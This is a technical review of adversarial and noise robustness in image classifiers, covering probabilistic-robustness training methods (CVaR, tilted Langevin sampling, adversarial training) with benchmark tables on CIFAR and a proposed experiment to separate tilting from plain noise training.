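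*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with a linear classifier and $d=2500$, where the random perturbation has to be at least 15 times as long as the adversarial one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also showed that an attacker restricted to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

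They checked the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. The measured perturbations were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. The smallest subspace they report had a hundredth of the full number of dimensions, for which the formula predicts a tenfold increase in length. An attacker restricted to a random subspace of this size therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest successful one, and a perturbation of that length can still be invisible in a photograph. The measurements are for this partly random attacker, and the theorem's constants are much looser for a single random direction.

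These networks are old, and none was trained for robustness. But the geometry still matters when interpreting an experiment like that of Wang and colleagues, because a model can have a low error under noise of a given Euclidean length and fail under an attack one-twentieth as long.

### From errors in noise to nearby attacks

Training on noise reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) measured how often random Gaussian perturbations cause a mistake for each image in the CIFAR test set. Models trained on noise still made many errors around most images, so a few difficult images could not account for the average error rate.

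Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an image with $d=3072$ pixel values, where the noise in each value is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all regions with a given probability, a half-space has the least probability within any given distance of it. If the errors filled a half-space, half of all noisy copies would lie within $2.33\sigma=0.233$ of an error, so at least half must lie that close whatever the shape of the error region. The noise has a length of about 5.5, so a typical noisy copy is more than twenty times nearer to an error than to the original image.

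The error rate in noise would have to fall below one in 3.5 million for this distance to reach 0.5. A model can therefore be 99 or even 99.99 per cent accurate in noise and still be vulnerable to very short attacks. The inequality applies to attacks that start from noisy copies of the image. The original image may be further from an error, though with a flat boundary its distance is also 0.233.

### Training between the average and the worst case

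More recent work directly targets *probabilistic robustness*, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a 2022 method that balances average and worst-case performance. The method draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of them. This average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) that the indicator penalty gave earlier.

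A later variant uses the *entropic value-at-risk*, which is closer to the KL penalty. For a fraction $\alpha$, it is the minimum over $\eta$ of the earlier bound $\psi+\eta r$, with $r=\log(1/\alpha)$. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues group this variant with CVaR because the two are conceptually similar, and they report no separate results for it in their main comparison.

The benchmark covers 229 trained models and includes the baseline missing from Wang and colleagues' experiment. The table gives results for one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. All robust methods used a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, in training. "Kept" is the average probability that the model still classifies an image correctly under uniform noise of the stated radius, taken over the images it classifies correctly without noise. This report adds "Overall", which is "Kept" multiplied by the accuracy without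 noise. It is a lower bound on accuracy over all noisy test images, since noise occasionally corrects a mistake. All figures are percentages.

| Training | No noise | Kept, 0.03 | Kept, 0.12 | Overall, 0.03 | Overall, 0.12 | 10-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 0.28 | 0 |
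| CVaR | 89.91 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 41.79 | 0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 50.86 | 46.34 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 48.22 | 44.01 |

AT-PR is a hybrid: it finds several point attacks on each image and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of errors.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The "kept" columns support this, since projected-gradient training beats noise training at both radii. But those columns exclude images that the adversarially trained model misclassifies even without noise. Over all images, noise training is about ten percentage points better at the radius used in training. It still leads at 0.08, by 85.6 to 82.1 per cent, and falls behind at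 0.1.

The choice of training noise also matters. A model trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6 per cent overall under uniform noise of radius 0.12, the same as projected-gradient training. Under Gaussian noise of that size it reaches only 65.8 per cent, while projected-gradient training reaches 76.7. Noise training is the fastest method and is hard to improve on when the noise has a known and moderate size, but adversarial training gives more protection when the noise is several times larger than expected. On this network, each pass through the data took 3 seconds for noise training, 30 for projected-gradient training, 61 for CVaR and 160 for AT-PR.

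The model in the CVaR row classifies 42 per cent of images correctly under the 10-step attack and 33 per cent under a 20-step version, but none under AutoAttack, an ensemble of stronger attacks, or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective. Like the KL-penalised objective, CVaR puts extra weight on the worst of a set of random draws. A 15-step projected-gradient attack, as in Wang and colleagues' test, could therefore make a KL-penalised model look much more robust than it is.

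### Training on samples from a tilted distribution

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, come close to a direct test of the spreading argument, although they present their method differently. They sample a perturbed image by Langevin dynamics from a density proportional to

$$p_{\mathrm{dis}}(z)\,e^{c f(z)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is a Gaussian around the original image. This is the tilted distribution with a Gaussian reference and $\eta=1/c$.

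Their theory then gives each sample a weight proportional to $e^{-cf(z)}$, which exactly undoes the tilt. They prove that, with many samples per image, the weighted gradient converges to the average gradient under $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$. That is the gradient of plain noise training. Their lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they state in terms of a KL divergence and two further quantities, simplifies accordingly. After the terms cancel, what remains is Markov's inequality:

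$$\Pr(\text{correct under noise})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}[f]}{\inf_{\text{errors}}f}.$$

With cross-entropy loss, every misclassified input has a loss of at least $\log 2$, because the model gives the true class a probability of at most one half. If the mean loss under noise is 0.1, the model therefore classifies at least 85.6 per cent of noisy copies correctly.

In practice Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir draw one sample per image and replace $c$ in the weights by a small constant, for example 0.001. Two samples whose losses differ by 5 then have weights that differ by half a per cent. The practical method is therefore almost the same as unweighted training on the tilted samples, and unweighted training follows the gradient of $\psi$, apart from errors in the sampling. They report this unweighted version as an ablation, which allows a comparison between training against a tilted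 density and training against projected-gradient point attacks:

| Data and network | Kept in noise of scale 0.1: point attack / tilted | Kept in noise of scale 0.2: point attack / tilted | Accuracy under attack: point attack / tilted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.26 / 94.86 | 77.03 / 79.81 | 45.80 / 32.15 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 95.59 / 94.63 | 79.98 / 79.25 | 46.54 / 31.99 |
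| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 89.27 / 90.47 | 46.90 / 59.83 | 22.48 / 16.84 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 92.06 / 91.65 | 58.99 / 63.98 | 24.04 / 16.92 |

Training on the tilted density lowers accuracy under attack by 6 to 15 percentage points. It improves robustness to the larger noise in three of the four cases, by as much as 13 points, but to the smaller noise in only one. One would expect roughly this from an adversary that spreads its perturbations. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with the penalised model beating gradient-trained models under attack as well.

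The comparison doesn't include a model trained on plain Gaussian noise, even though the theory recommends that training. In the last row, with noise of scale 0.2, the weighted version scores 67.12 per cent, 3 points more than the unweighted one. The weights differ so little that they are unlikely to explain this gap, so some differences of this size may come from variation between training runs.

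### A test that could separate tilting from noise training

An experiment on the penalised method needs to compare four ways of training the same network on the same data: ordinary training, training with plain noise drawn from $\nu$, adversarial training with a well-tuned projected-gradient attack, and training with the KL penalty at several values of $\eta$. The robust methods should all use the same norm and radius, and each needs several training runs. Plain noise training should also use as many random draws per step as the penalised method, because extra draws reduce the variance of the gradient even without a tilt.

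The range for $\eta$ can be set from the standard deviation $s$ of the loss under the reference, measured on the noise-trained model and averaged over images. If the loss is roughly Gaussian under the noise, the tilted distribution raises the expected loss by $s^2/\eta$, and its divergence from the reference is $s^2/(2\eta^2)$ nats. At $\eta=10s$ the increase is $s/10$, so the objective is close to that of noise training. The divergence is 0.5 nats at $\eta=s$ and 4.5 at $\eta=s/3$, which is near 4.85, the most that 128 draws can represent. For smaller $\eta$, the method needs a gradient-based sampler.

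The noise tests should use noise sizes below, at and above the training radius, and report accuracy over all test images. An average can hide rare errors, so the share of images with an error probability below 1 per cent is also worth reporting. PRBench estimates this share from 100 draws per image, which is too few for a 1 per cent limit. An image with a true error probability of 2 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of passing, because it passes with at most one error in 100 draws. With 1,000 draws and at most ten errors allowed, that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

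For the point attacks, an image should count as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack in a set. The set should include projected gradient descent with many steps and random restarts, AutoAttack, and a method that needs no gradients. Running the attacks at a maximum-norm radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, checks that they work. At this radius the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a deterministic classifier must always give the same label. On ten equally common classes, an accuracy above 10 per cent therefore proves that the attack is failing.

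| Measurement | Mere noise training | A real effect of the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the random draws | Nearly equal | Clearly unequal for many images |
| Results as $\eta$ falls from $10s$ to $s/3$ | No change beyond the variation between runs | Steady change |
| Rare errors in noise | As frequent as with plain noise training | Less frequent, perhaps with lower average accuracy |
| Accuracy under the strongest attacks | Same as with plain noise training, often near zero | Higher than with plain noise training |

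Doing better than adversarial training under noise would not distinguish between the two columns, because plain noise training already does better on CIFAR-10 at the radius used to train both methods.
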